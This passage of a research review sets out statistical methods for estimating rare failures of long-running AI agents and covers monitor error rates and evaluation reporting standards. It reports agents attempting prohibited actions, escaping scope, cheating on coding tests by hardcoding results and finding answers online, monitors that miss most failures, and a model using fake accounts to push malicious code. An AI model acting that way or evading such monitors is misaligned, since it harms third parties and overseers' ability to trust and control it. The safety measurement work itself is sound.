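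The formula can also set a limit on retries. With hazards of 1% each, an operator who accepts a 5% risk of escape can allow five attempts, because a sixth would raise the risk to 5.7%. This limit doesn't hold if the hazards change during the run, for example because the agent becomes more reckless as its budget runs out.

Safe stopping has the largest effect when the task is impossible, because the run can't end in success. With an escape hazard of 1% per attempt and no safe stopping, every run would eventually escape. If the agent also has a 9% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, only 10% of runs ever escape. But the scaffold has to let the agent stop. Bouke describes a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and the agent tried to give up seven more times.

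The escape hazard itself has two parts:

$$e_t = a_t\,b_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the probability that the agent attempts something outside its scope, and $b_t$ is the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in 3. Counting only completed actions would give a rate of 12%, although the agent tried in 92% of runs. The same agent could cause far more harm in an environment with weaker barriers.

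Researchers can estimate the hazards from logs if they fix the budget and define an attempt in advance. A fixed budget ensures that no run ends early because of what the agent was doing. An attempt can be a tool call, a turn or a full try at the task, but the definition must stay the same throughout. To separate $a$ from $b$, researchers must also know how the environment responds to prohibited actions, so they must record blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Even then, an agent that knows its budget may behave differently with a larger one, so an estimate for ten attempts may not hold for a hundred. Bouke's audit of published evaluations found none that released everything the full model needs.

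The risk to a company that runs many agents also depends on whether the agents fail independently. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of escaping and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. If a shared fault makes them all escape together or not at all, that chance is 1%, but any escape would involve all 100 agents.

### When an agent keeps its progress

Exposure also builds up faster when an agent can continue from where its last attempt failed. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, called milestones. In these tests, a clean record means that the agent never passed a milestone. If the chance of passing each of $k$ milestones is a small number $p$, the chance of completing the task within a large number $B$ of attempts is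 approximately

$$Bp^k \;\text{ if each failure sends the agent back to the start,} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \;\text{ if it keeps its progress}$$

As long as the overall risk is small, ten times as many attempts make completion about ten times as likely in the first case and about 10,000 times as likely in the second, with four milestones.

The paper applies exact versions of these formulas to a published test with four milestones, in which the agent failed all ten runs at each one. The aim was to show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The 40 failures support this bound for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure erases the agent's progress (185 with a computer-assisted proof), but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that can save files or credentials between attempts is closer to the case where progress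 is kept.

Both figures assume that an agent reaching a milestone on its own would do no better than one that testers placed there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this assumption. The assumption fails if the attempts share a hidden cause, such as a weak password that makes every step easy.

### When the monitor makes mistakes

With thousands of long runs, people can't read every trajectory, so a language model often has to look for failures. If failures are rare, even a very accurate monitor can distort the count. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the share of failures that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is

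$$\text{flagged} = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs fail, and the monitor catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean runs. It will flag about 9 real failures and 10 clean runs, so about half the alarms are false and the apparent failure rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true 0.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses the same rates to show that false alarms matter most when violations are rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, the apparent rate would be 11 times the true one.

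Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $\theta$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the result, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in this notation is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{flagged}-f}{r-f}$$

Researchers have to estimate the monitor's error rates, usually from a set of runs that people have also graded, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. For rare failures, this set has to be very large. Suppose people check 1,000 clean runs to measure the false-alarm rate. The monitor would flag one of them on average, but it could easily flag none or two. The corrected failure rate in the example would be 0.21% if it flagged none and slightly below zero if it flagged two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected figure can have a larger error than the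 uncorrected one.

When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people check every flagged run. In the example, they would read 19 trajectories instead of 10,000 and could remove all the false alarms. This doesn't help with failures the monitor missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that monitored deployed customer agents found only 18 to 22% of the known failure patterns. The paper argues that when such a monitor reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without data from human graders.

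If human grading shows that the monitor catches a share $r$ of failures, clean results become useful again, but the limit rises from $3/n$ to about $3/(rn)$. With a monitor that catches one failure in five, 299 unflagged runs rule out only rates above about 5%, and ruling out 1 in 100 takes 1,497 runs. These figures assume that the monitor catches the failure in question at the same rate $r$. It may never catch a kind of failure that was missing from the graded examples or that the agent conceals.

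People can look for failures the monitor missed by reading a random sample of the runs it did not flag. The rule of three applies to this sample too, so if they read 300 runs and find no failures, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still contain one.

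## Can rare failures be estimated without thousands of full runs?

Researchers have estimated the probability of harmful outputs in short language model responses with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that plain repetition needs. Nobody has yet shown similar savings for long agent runs, and some of the methods get worse as outputs get longer.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling. Testers can estimate rare failures in three main ways: extrapolating from the riskiest cases seen so far, sampling from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference, or restarting runs from the points where they came closest to failing.

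### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries that each got one safe answer may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in a billion. Much of the risk after release often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these will be when a model receives many more queries than it did in testing.

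They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values approximately follows one of three distributions. The researchers assume that it is the Gumbel distribution here. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

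They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The highest score among $n$ queries should be near the point where $S=1/n$, so the forecast is

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

where $a$ is negative and $Q_p(n)$ is the forecast converted back to a probability. (The paper prints a minus sign before $b$, which contradicts its own previous line.)

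According to this formula, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase then halves the exponent, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for the worst of 100,000. A developer who saw only safe answers to 1,000 queries should then expect 100,000 queries to include one that elicits the behaviour one time in ten.

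Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query draws out the target output) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

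The Gumbel forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The method would be hard to use on long runs because it needs an elicitation probability for every query. Jones and colleagues mostly got these with little compute, by calculating how likely the model was to write one particular sentence. An agent can delete a database with many different commands, after many different histories, so there is no single sentence to check. The alternative is to repeat each query, as they did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. Even 100 runs of each of 1,000 agent tasks would be 100,000 full runs, while simply running the agent until a failure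 appears needs only 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure.

The forecast also covers only larger numbers of queries, not longer runs, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws $k$ outputs from an altered model $q$, which fails more often than the real model $p$, and weights each failure by how likely the real model was to produce it compared with the altered one:

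$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if output $x_i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real model fails 1 time in 1,000 and the altered model fails half the time, with every failing output 500 times as likely as before. About 50 of 100 outputs from the altered model will be failures. Each counts as 1/500, so the estimate is $50/500/100$, or 1 in 1,000. A tester who drew 100 outputs from the real model instead would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

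*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the altered model by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it writes. To get harmful answers, the researchers weaken the activations associated with refusing. Stronger steering produces more failures, but those failures are less like the real model's. The researchers therefore blend the two models' token probabilities and let the real model take over after a set number of tokens. An automatic search chooses the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

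They tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 steered samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500. At that probability, 10,000 ordinary samples contain one failure on average, so the comparison is very noisy. The comparison also excludes requests for which ordinary sampling found no failures, so the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, are unconfirmed.

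Angell and colleagues then had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. The most harmful of 25 rewordings raised that estimate for Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An agent's failure rate might likewise depend on how its task is worded, so a precise estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on closed models.

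### Why the weights become unstable

The weight $p(x)/q(x)$ is a product of one factor per token, so small differences between the models build up over a long output. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two equally good phrasings that have nothing to do with failure. The real model picks each half the time, while the altered model picks one of them 55% of the time. The tester then needs about 1.7 times as many samples for the same precision after 50 such choices, and about 23,000 times as many after 1,000.

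Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but tested only single responses. The formula multiplies the ratios for the model's own turns. The user's replies add no ratios, because the user would respond to a given history in the same way whichever model wrote it. The same should hold for an agent's environment, but the product would still include the agent's own tokens, which number in the thousands or millions. Steering only a few steps would shorten the product if the tester knew which steps mattered.

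The estimate can also look stable when it is wrong. Suppose half of a 1-in-1,000 failure rate comes from a second kind of failure, which the altered model produces only once in 10,000 outputs. About 99% of the time, a sample of 100 outputs will not include this failure, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. The other 1% of the time, the failure will appear once with a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to about 5%, some 50 times the true rate. The method is right on average, but a tester who runs it once will probably get an answer that is too low and see no sign that anything is missing.

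In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate rare agent failures. They create the altered model by training instead of steering. For a chosen word that appears in fewer than 1 in 10 million outputs, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting training. But they used two small models and outputs of at most 50 tokens, and training took 38,400 sampled outputs per event. That many ordinary runs would give a 95% chance of seeing a failure as rare as 1 in 13,000, so for agents the method would be more efficient only for even rarer failures, unless training needed far fewer outputs.

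### Restarting from saved states

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. The technique dates back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, which *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) cites. For an agent, the tester would save the state of each run that reaches the first stage, start many continuations from those states, and repeat this at each later stage. With three stages, the probability of failure is

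$$P(\text{failure}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\,P(\text{failure}\mid A_2)$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the events of reaching the first and second stages. In this invented example, an agent that is supposed to tidy a test database sometimes deletes real customer data.

| Stage | Started | Reached this stage | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets write access to the live database | 100 runs | 10 | 1 in 10 |
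| Agent runs a command on the live database | 100 continuations | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| The command deletes customer data | 100 continuations | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

The tester saw ten failures from 100 runs and 200 shorter continuations. Plain repetition would need about 10,000 full runs to produce ten failures. If all the continuations are independent, the standard error is about 54% of the estimate, which is what roughly 3,400 full runs would give.

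However, continuations from the same saved state share its history, so they may not be independent. Suppose each state saved at the first stage has a 10% chance of being one that always leads to the second stage, and the others never do. The 100 continuations from the ten saved states are then only as informative as ten runs. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten states leads to the second stage, in which case the estimate is zero.

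### How close is a run to failing?

Splitting also needs a score that shows which unfinished runs are closest to failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured how much the score matters. They paused a group of partly written responses at intervals, copied some and dropped others, and adjusted each response's weight so that the total probability stayed the same. They prove that this keeps the estimate right on average whatever the score, so a bad score only makes it less precise.

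In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best score used the model's internal activations at first and switched to a toxicity classifier later. With that score, the method was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. With the classifier as the only score, it was 0.38 times as efficient. An opening that will later turn toxic may not contain anything toxic yet, which makes it hard for the classifier to recognise.

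The savings may also depend on how rare the behaviour is. Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gave each of three kinds of harmful response, making five estimates per kind with 1,024 responses per estimate. For a behaviour that occurred in 0.25% of responses, the estimates varied less than half as much as expected from plain sampling. There was no clear benefit for a behaviour that occurred in 2.6% of responses, and for one that occurred in 3.8%, the estimates varied more than expected from plain sampling.

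Some behaviours have an obvious score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models write extremely long responses, using the number of tokens as the score. The method keeps the prompts that led to the longest responses, varies them, and repeats. It needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's weights, so the researchers could also test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it searches over artificial prompts instead of restarting unfinished responses, and the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

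Most agent failures have no such score. As Yang and colleagues point out, an agent either deleted important data or it didn't. The ideal score would be the probability of failure from the current point onwards, but at the start of a run that is the number the tester is trying to estimate. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn the stages from data for multi-turn conversations. Another option is a monitor that predicts failure from an unfinished run, such as PrefixGuard, described in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026). However, a monitor trained on common failures may not recognise the start of a rare one.

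No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used splitting to estimate a rare failure rate for agents that use tools. The closest is *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which restarted two coding agents from intermediate points in 107 failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. Its purpose was to find where ordinary failures began, not how often rare ones happen.

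These results suggest that language models may be poor at choosing restart points. Four leading models read the failed runs and marked the steps where they judged that the agent had gone wrong. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step.

### Can the environment be restored?

A continuation is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original run, so the tester has to save the environment along with the model's history. *Belayer* (2026) does this for agents in training. It saves the environment while the model is writing its next response, so the agent rarely has to wait. After a crash, it recovers in a fresh container.

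A saved container does not include everything an agent can affect. If the agent has emailed a customer, restoring its files won't unsend the message, and ten continuations may send that customer ten more. A login that was valid when the tester saved the run may have expired by the time the run restarts. The continuations would then measure how the agent behaves after an interruption, which may be more or less dangerous than how it behaves without one.

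Testers can check whether saving and restarting affects the results by doing it to randomly chosen runs. These should reach the next stage about as often as uninterrupted runs. They don't need to replay the model's exact tokens, because the continuations are supposed to differ.

### Failures that start in an unexpected way

In the database example, suppose another 1 in 1,000 runs delete customer data because the agent reruns an old setup script that has its own access to the live database. These runs skip the first stage, so the tester would never save and restart them. The true failure rate is 2 in 1,000, but the three-stage estimate will stay at about 1 in 1,000, however many continuations the tester adds. The initial 100 runs have only about a 10% chance of including a failure caused by the script.

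Liu and colleagues' weighted method avoids this systematic error because it also continues some runs that look safe, but most individual estimates would still miss the setup script. Steering has the same weakness if it makes the agent more willing to break rules but no more likely to rerun old scripts. Extrapolation can't help if none of the tested tasks has such a script.

Searching outwards from known outputs can fail too. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that makes small changes to existing sequences. Yang and colleagues tested this method on events whose true probabilities they knew. It was accurate for moderately common events but found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

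A tester who uses these methods should therefore still spend part of the budget on ordinary full-length runs. These runs measure an already suspected failure inefficiently, but they don't depend on a guess about how failures begin.

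## What should a report of long-run results contain?

A report on long agent runs should state, for every run the researchers started, which system it used, what limits applied, and how and when it ended. Published standards cover the model's version and settings fairly well but are less consistent about repeated runs. None of the three standards compared in the table below has an item on when during a run a failure happened.

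### What existing standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a new model's system card should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit. For statistical uncertainty, a developer meets the minimum by giving a confidence interval or a similar measure, and earns full credit by also giving the number of runs. For agents, the developer should describe the scaffold, tools and environment. Full credit also requires reporting settings such as temperature and any limits on time or tokens.

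Readers also need to know how researchers calculated a confidence interval, as STREAM's sample text shows. In the sample, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The sample doesn't include the method, but the interval is the average plus or minus two standard errors, based on the spread between runs. It therefore applies only to these questions, not to others of the same kind.

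*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Its checklist covers the model's version, the scaffold, the auditors' access, time and computing power, and any financial ties between the auditors and the developer. It also covers which later changes would make the result obsolete. It omits repeated runs and confidence intervals because the paper leaves such details to existing guidance on each type of test.

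Government guidance is more specific about repetition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) draws on the work of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to run each test item several times, report the uncertainty, and record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the evaluation code. It also advises them to keep full logs and a list of the settings they tried and discarded. The guide formally excludes agent evaluations but says many of its practices apply to them.

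The network's guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers automated benchmarks for both language models and agents, and adoption is voluntary.

The EU comes closest to a legal requirement. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of this chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must also bring out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art, such as better scaffolds or more computation. Companies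 submit their reports to the EU's AI Office, so these rules don't guarantee that outside researchers will see the details.

The table compares the three most detailed documents.

| Information | STREAM | Audit Cards | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of repeated runs | For full credit | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the provider |
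| Limits on the agent's time or tokens | For full credit | No | Only reasoning effort |
| Discarded attempts | No | No | Discarded settings |
| Logs | One example response | No | Keep them all |
| When each run failed | No | No | No |

### How far practice falls short

Many researchers don't follow even the basic advice. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

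For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the few details needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, they also included the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. No agent result included the evaluation plan or the limits.

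Developers reported less than third parties did. Reuel and colleagues had results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the third parties gave 16.6% of the basic details and the developers gave none. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers gathered much of the data automatically from leaderboards and shared databases, which may omit details that a paper states, such as the temperature.

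In the same collection, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, so readers can rarely check a result against another report. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling variation, but readers can't tell which ones without the number of runs.

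Safety evaluations of agents often leave out how runs ended. Bouke audited 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 87, researchers recorded whether the agent acted outside its permitted scope or cheated on the task. They fully counted safe stopping, such as handing an impossible task back to a human, as a separate outcome in only 26. Only 20 evaluations met both conditions. In 79, researchers did not separate running out of budget from failure. Researchers counted attempts in 17 different units, from single tool calls to minutes, and in 90 evaluations they did not state whether the agent knew its budget. None of the evaluations reported every field needed to estimate the hazards of completion, safe stopping and escape.

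In one case that Bouke cites, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, but only 9% of the time when it could flag a task for a human. The benchmark did not record flags as a separate outcome, so readers can't tell how often the agent stopped safely and how often it kept trying honestly until it failed.

These counts depend on judgement. A second person who coded a sample of 30 evaluations agreed with the first only 73 to 77% of the time on whether researchers had separated budget exhaustion from failure, recorded blocked attempts or released trajectories. Bouke also counted evaluations that didn't mention budget exhaustion as not separating it from failure. If the unclear cases were read differently, the figure of 79 could rise to 90, and the figure of 20 could be anywhere from 19 to 27. But even on the most generous reading, none of the evaluations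 with step-by-step trajectories met all the conditions.

Reports of real incidents have similar gaps. In nine of the 22 that Bouke examined, readers can't tell whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. Five omit whether the agent stopped or tried to. The reports also describe the action that succeeded but not how many actions the environment had blocked before it. Bouke recommends that incident reports state whether the task was possible, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, what let the action through, how many agents took part, and when the event happened, was detected and was disclosed.

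### What a reader needs

Bouke proposes a record for evaluations with one row per attempt. Each row gives the attempt's number, what happened, whether the environment blocked the attempt, and whether the run then ended or reached its limit. The list below combines this record with the other standards.

The last column applies the list to an invented evaluation in which an agent has up to 24 hours to move a simulated company's records to a new database. The agent must not change any file outside one folder, and the testers end a run as soon as it does.

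| Item | Why readers need it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot, provider and dates | To know which system ran, and to check for updates during the experiment | Larch-2, snapshot of October 2, from the developer's API, November 9–20, 2026 |
| Scaffold version | The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent | Code version 4f1c9e, which summarises the history after 200,000 tokens |
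| Sampling settings | They affect how much runs vary and how often they succeed | Default temperature, no seed, high reasoning effort |
| Environment and resource limits | More memory, time or tokens can raise the success rate | Fixed container image, no internet, 16 GB of memory, 24 hours, 60 million tokens; the agent knows only the time limit |
| Runs started and discarded, with reasons | Discarding bad runs can inflate the result | 43 started, 3 discarded because the container crashed before the model's first call |
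| Stopping rule | Stopping at a lucky moment can inflate the result | 40 usable runs, a number the testers chose on November 6 |
| Outcomes by step or hour | Failures may become more likely later on | See the next table |
| Censored runs | A run that was still going had not failed yet | 5 reached 24 hours, 3 ran out of tokens |
| Blocked attempts | They show what the agent would do with weaker barriers | The agent tried to change outside files in 11 runs and succeeded in 3 |
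| Intervals and method | To know how precise a result is, and for which tasks | Completed: 60% (45–74%). Changed outside files: 7.5% (2.6–20%). 95% Wilson intervals, for this task only |
| Grader error | Wrong grades bias the result, and more runs don't fix that | A program detects changed files. A language model grades completion, and people who regraded 20 runs disagreed once |
| Trajectories | To check the grades and look for behaviour that nobody counted | Public with passwords removed; a government institute holds the full version |

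Here is how the 40 invented runs ended.

| Hours | Still running at the start | Completed | Stopped safely | Changed outside files | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–12 | 34 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12–18 | 23 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 18–24 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the testers had counted every ending other than success as a failure, they would have reported 24 successes and 16 failures. But the agent broke the rule in only three of those 16 runs. In five it asked for help, and in the other eight it was still working when it reached a limit.

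Two of those three did so in the last six hours, when only 13 runs were still going. That is 15% of the remaining runs, compared with at most 3% in any earlier period. Three events are too few to show that the risk rises as a run goes on, but they are a good reason to test longer runs before letting this agent work for two days.

Three of the 40 runs ran out of tokens before hour 24. The rate of breaking the rule by then is 7.5% if none of the three would have broken it and 15% if all of them would have. Treating them as censored gives 8.3%, but this assumes that running out of tokens was unrelated to the risk of breaking the rule.

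The interval understates the uncertainty in the completion rate, because one disagreement in 20 regraded runs is compatible with a grading error rate of up to 25%.

### Selective reporting

A researcher can mislead readers by choosing which runs to report, even if every reported result is accurate. An agent that finishes a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of finishing it at least once in ten attempts. If the researcher publishes only a successful run, readers can't tell this agent from one that always succeeds.

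McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum score across runs to be useful in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a single dangerous answer can do serious harm. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts, so readers need that number too. They also need the average to know what usually happens.

Restarting failed runs has a similar effect. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and the tester retries every failed run once without disclosing it, the reported rate will be 84%. This can also happen by accident. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a harmless server error occurs in 20% of all runs. A tester who looks for errors only after a failure, and repeats any failed run that had one, will report a success rate of 56%. To avoid this, the tester should apply the same check to every run, preferably with a program that has no access to the outcome. In the invented evaluation,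 the three discarded runs crashed before the agent had done anything, so leaving them out can't favour the agent.

A tester who keeps checking the results can also stop when they look good. Suppose an agent causes damage in 10% of runs, and the tester wants to report 20 clean runs in a row. A single batch of 20 will be clean only 12% of the time. But if the tester starts counting again after each failure, a streak of 20 will come eventually, after 72 runs on average. A report of only those 20 runs would seem to rule out failure rates above 14%, although the full record would contain several failures.

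Comparisons between agents have the same problem. If the tester checks after each fifth of the runs and stops at the first significant result, a test at the 5% level will wrongly show a difference between two equally good agents about 14% of the time. The tester can prevent this by choosing the number of runs in advance or by using a statistical method that allows repeated checks. The International Network considers it best practice to preregister an evaluation by agreeing on its aims and methods before collecting data. A dated plan also lets readers check whether the testers followed it.

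Researchers can also be selective before the final runs begin, by trying many prompts and scaffolds on the same tasks and keeping the best. The network therefore recommends tuning and testing on separate tasks, with 70 to 80% for tuning as a starting point. With a set of 20 long tasks, this would leave only four to six for the final test. But the guide says the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage, so someone with few tasks could reasonably tune on a handful and keep most for the final test.

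Researchers are sometimes right to leave results out, if they explain why. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid to test one scaffold on τ-bench's airline tasks when they discovered that the scaffold's built-in examples included some of the test tasks. They excluded the scaffold and explained why in their paper.

### What logs reveal

Kapoor and colleagues found that problem by searching their logs, and have published the logs of every run in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The logs contain over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 per run. They used a language model to search 1,634 of the transcripts for specific kinds of behaviour.

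Scores alone would have hidden much of what the transcripts revealed. On a benchmark of web research tasks, agents found the official answers online in eight cases. On other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so it may not have been entirely responsible for the failure. People checked a sample of the transcripts that a language model had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not cases the model missed. Other researchers can look for missed cases because the logs are public.

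Testers can also use logs to repair their own evaluations. CAISI, a centre at NIST, describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its tests.

### Objections to releasing logs

The most practical objection to publishing logs is that they can spoil a test, because they contain the tasks and often the solutions. Future models might train on them, or agents might find them online, as they did in Kapoor and colleagues' runs. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing a task's logs only after they retire the task, or by publishing logs for only some tasks. They can also release Bouke's step-by-step record without the text. Readers could then calculate when runs failed, but they couldn't check whether an agent had cheated, so someone independent should still see the full logs.

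Logs may also contain private data. An agent that answers real customers will leave their names, messages and perhaps passwords in its trajectory. Tests with invented customers mostly avoid this. When the data are real, researchers can remove the private parts and mark each gap, so readers can still see that a step took place. Staufer and colleagues include a question about removed information in their checklist. Removing names may not be enough if the rest of a conversation identifies the person. In that case, only approved researchers should have access to the logs.

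Publishing some logs would help people do harm, for example by showing how an agent broke into a system or planned a dangerous experiment. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust the body's judgement. The statement is more useful if it makes clear whether the body saw every run or only those the developer selected.

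These objections don't apply to most of the list. The number of runs, the reasons for discarding any, the stopping rule and the method used to calculate an interval reveal no test answers, personal data or dangerous instructions. A company with good reasons to withhold its logs can still publish them.

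## Can a single long run support a safety claim?

A single run can prove that an agent is capable of a dangerous action, but it can't show how often the agent would take it. If the action doesn't occur in the run, that is weak evidence that the agent would never take it. A longer run adds less evidence than its length suggests, because each step depends on the steps before it.

### What one run can prove

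In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

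Any one of those nine transcripts is enough to refute the claim that Mythos 5 never does such things in this kind of test, no matter how many clean runs follow. The transcripts don't refute the narrower claim that the model never does such things with its safeguards on, because AISI tested it without safeguards.

One run would have been almost useless for estimating the rate. If a behaviour occurs in the only run, any rate above 5% is compatible with that result at 95% confidence, and if it doesn't occur, any rate below 95% is compatible. With 43 runs, the estimate is 21%, and the 95% interval is 11 to 35% if the runs were independent. At a rate of 21%, a tester with one run would have had a 79% chance of missing the behaviour.

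A clean run is even weaker evidence if the agent had no opportunity to misbehave. Bouke describes an experiment with 1,800 runs that varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the agent's constraints and the presence of an unsafe opportunity. The harmful effect appeared only when the constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity it could use, so a tester who saw only runs without that combination would have missed it.

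Someone also has to notice the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

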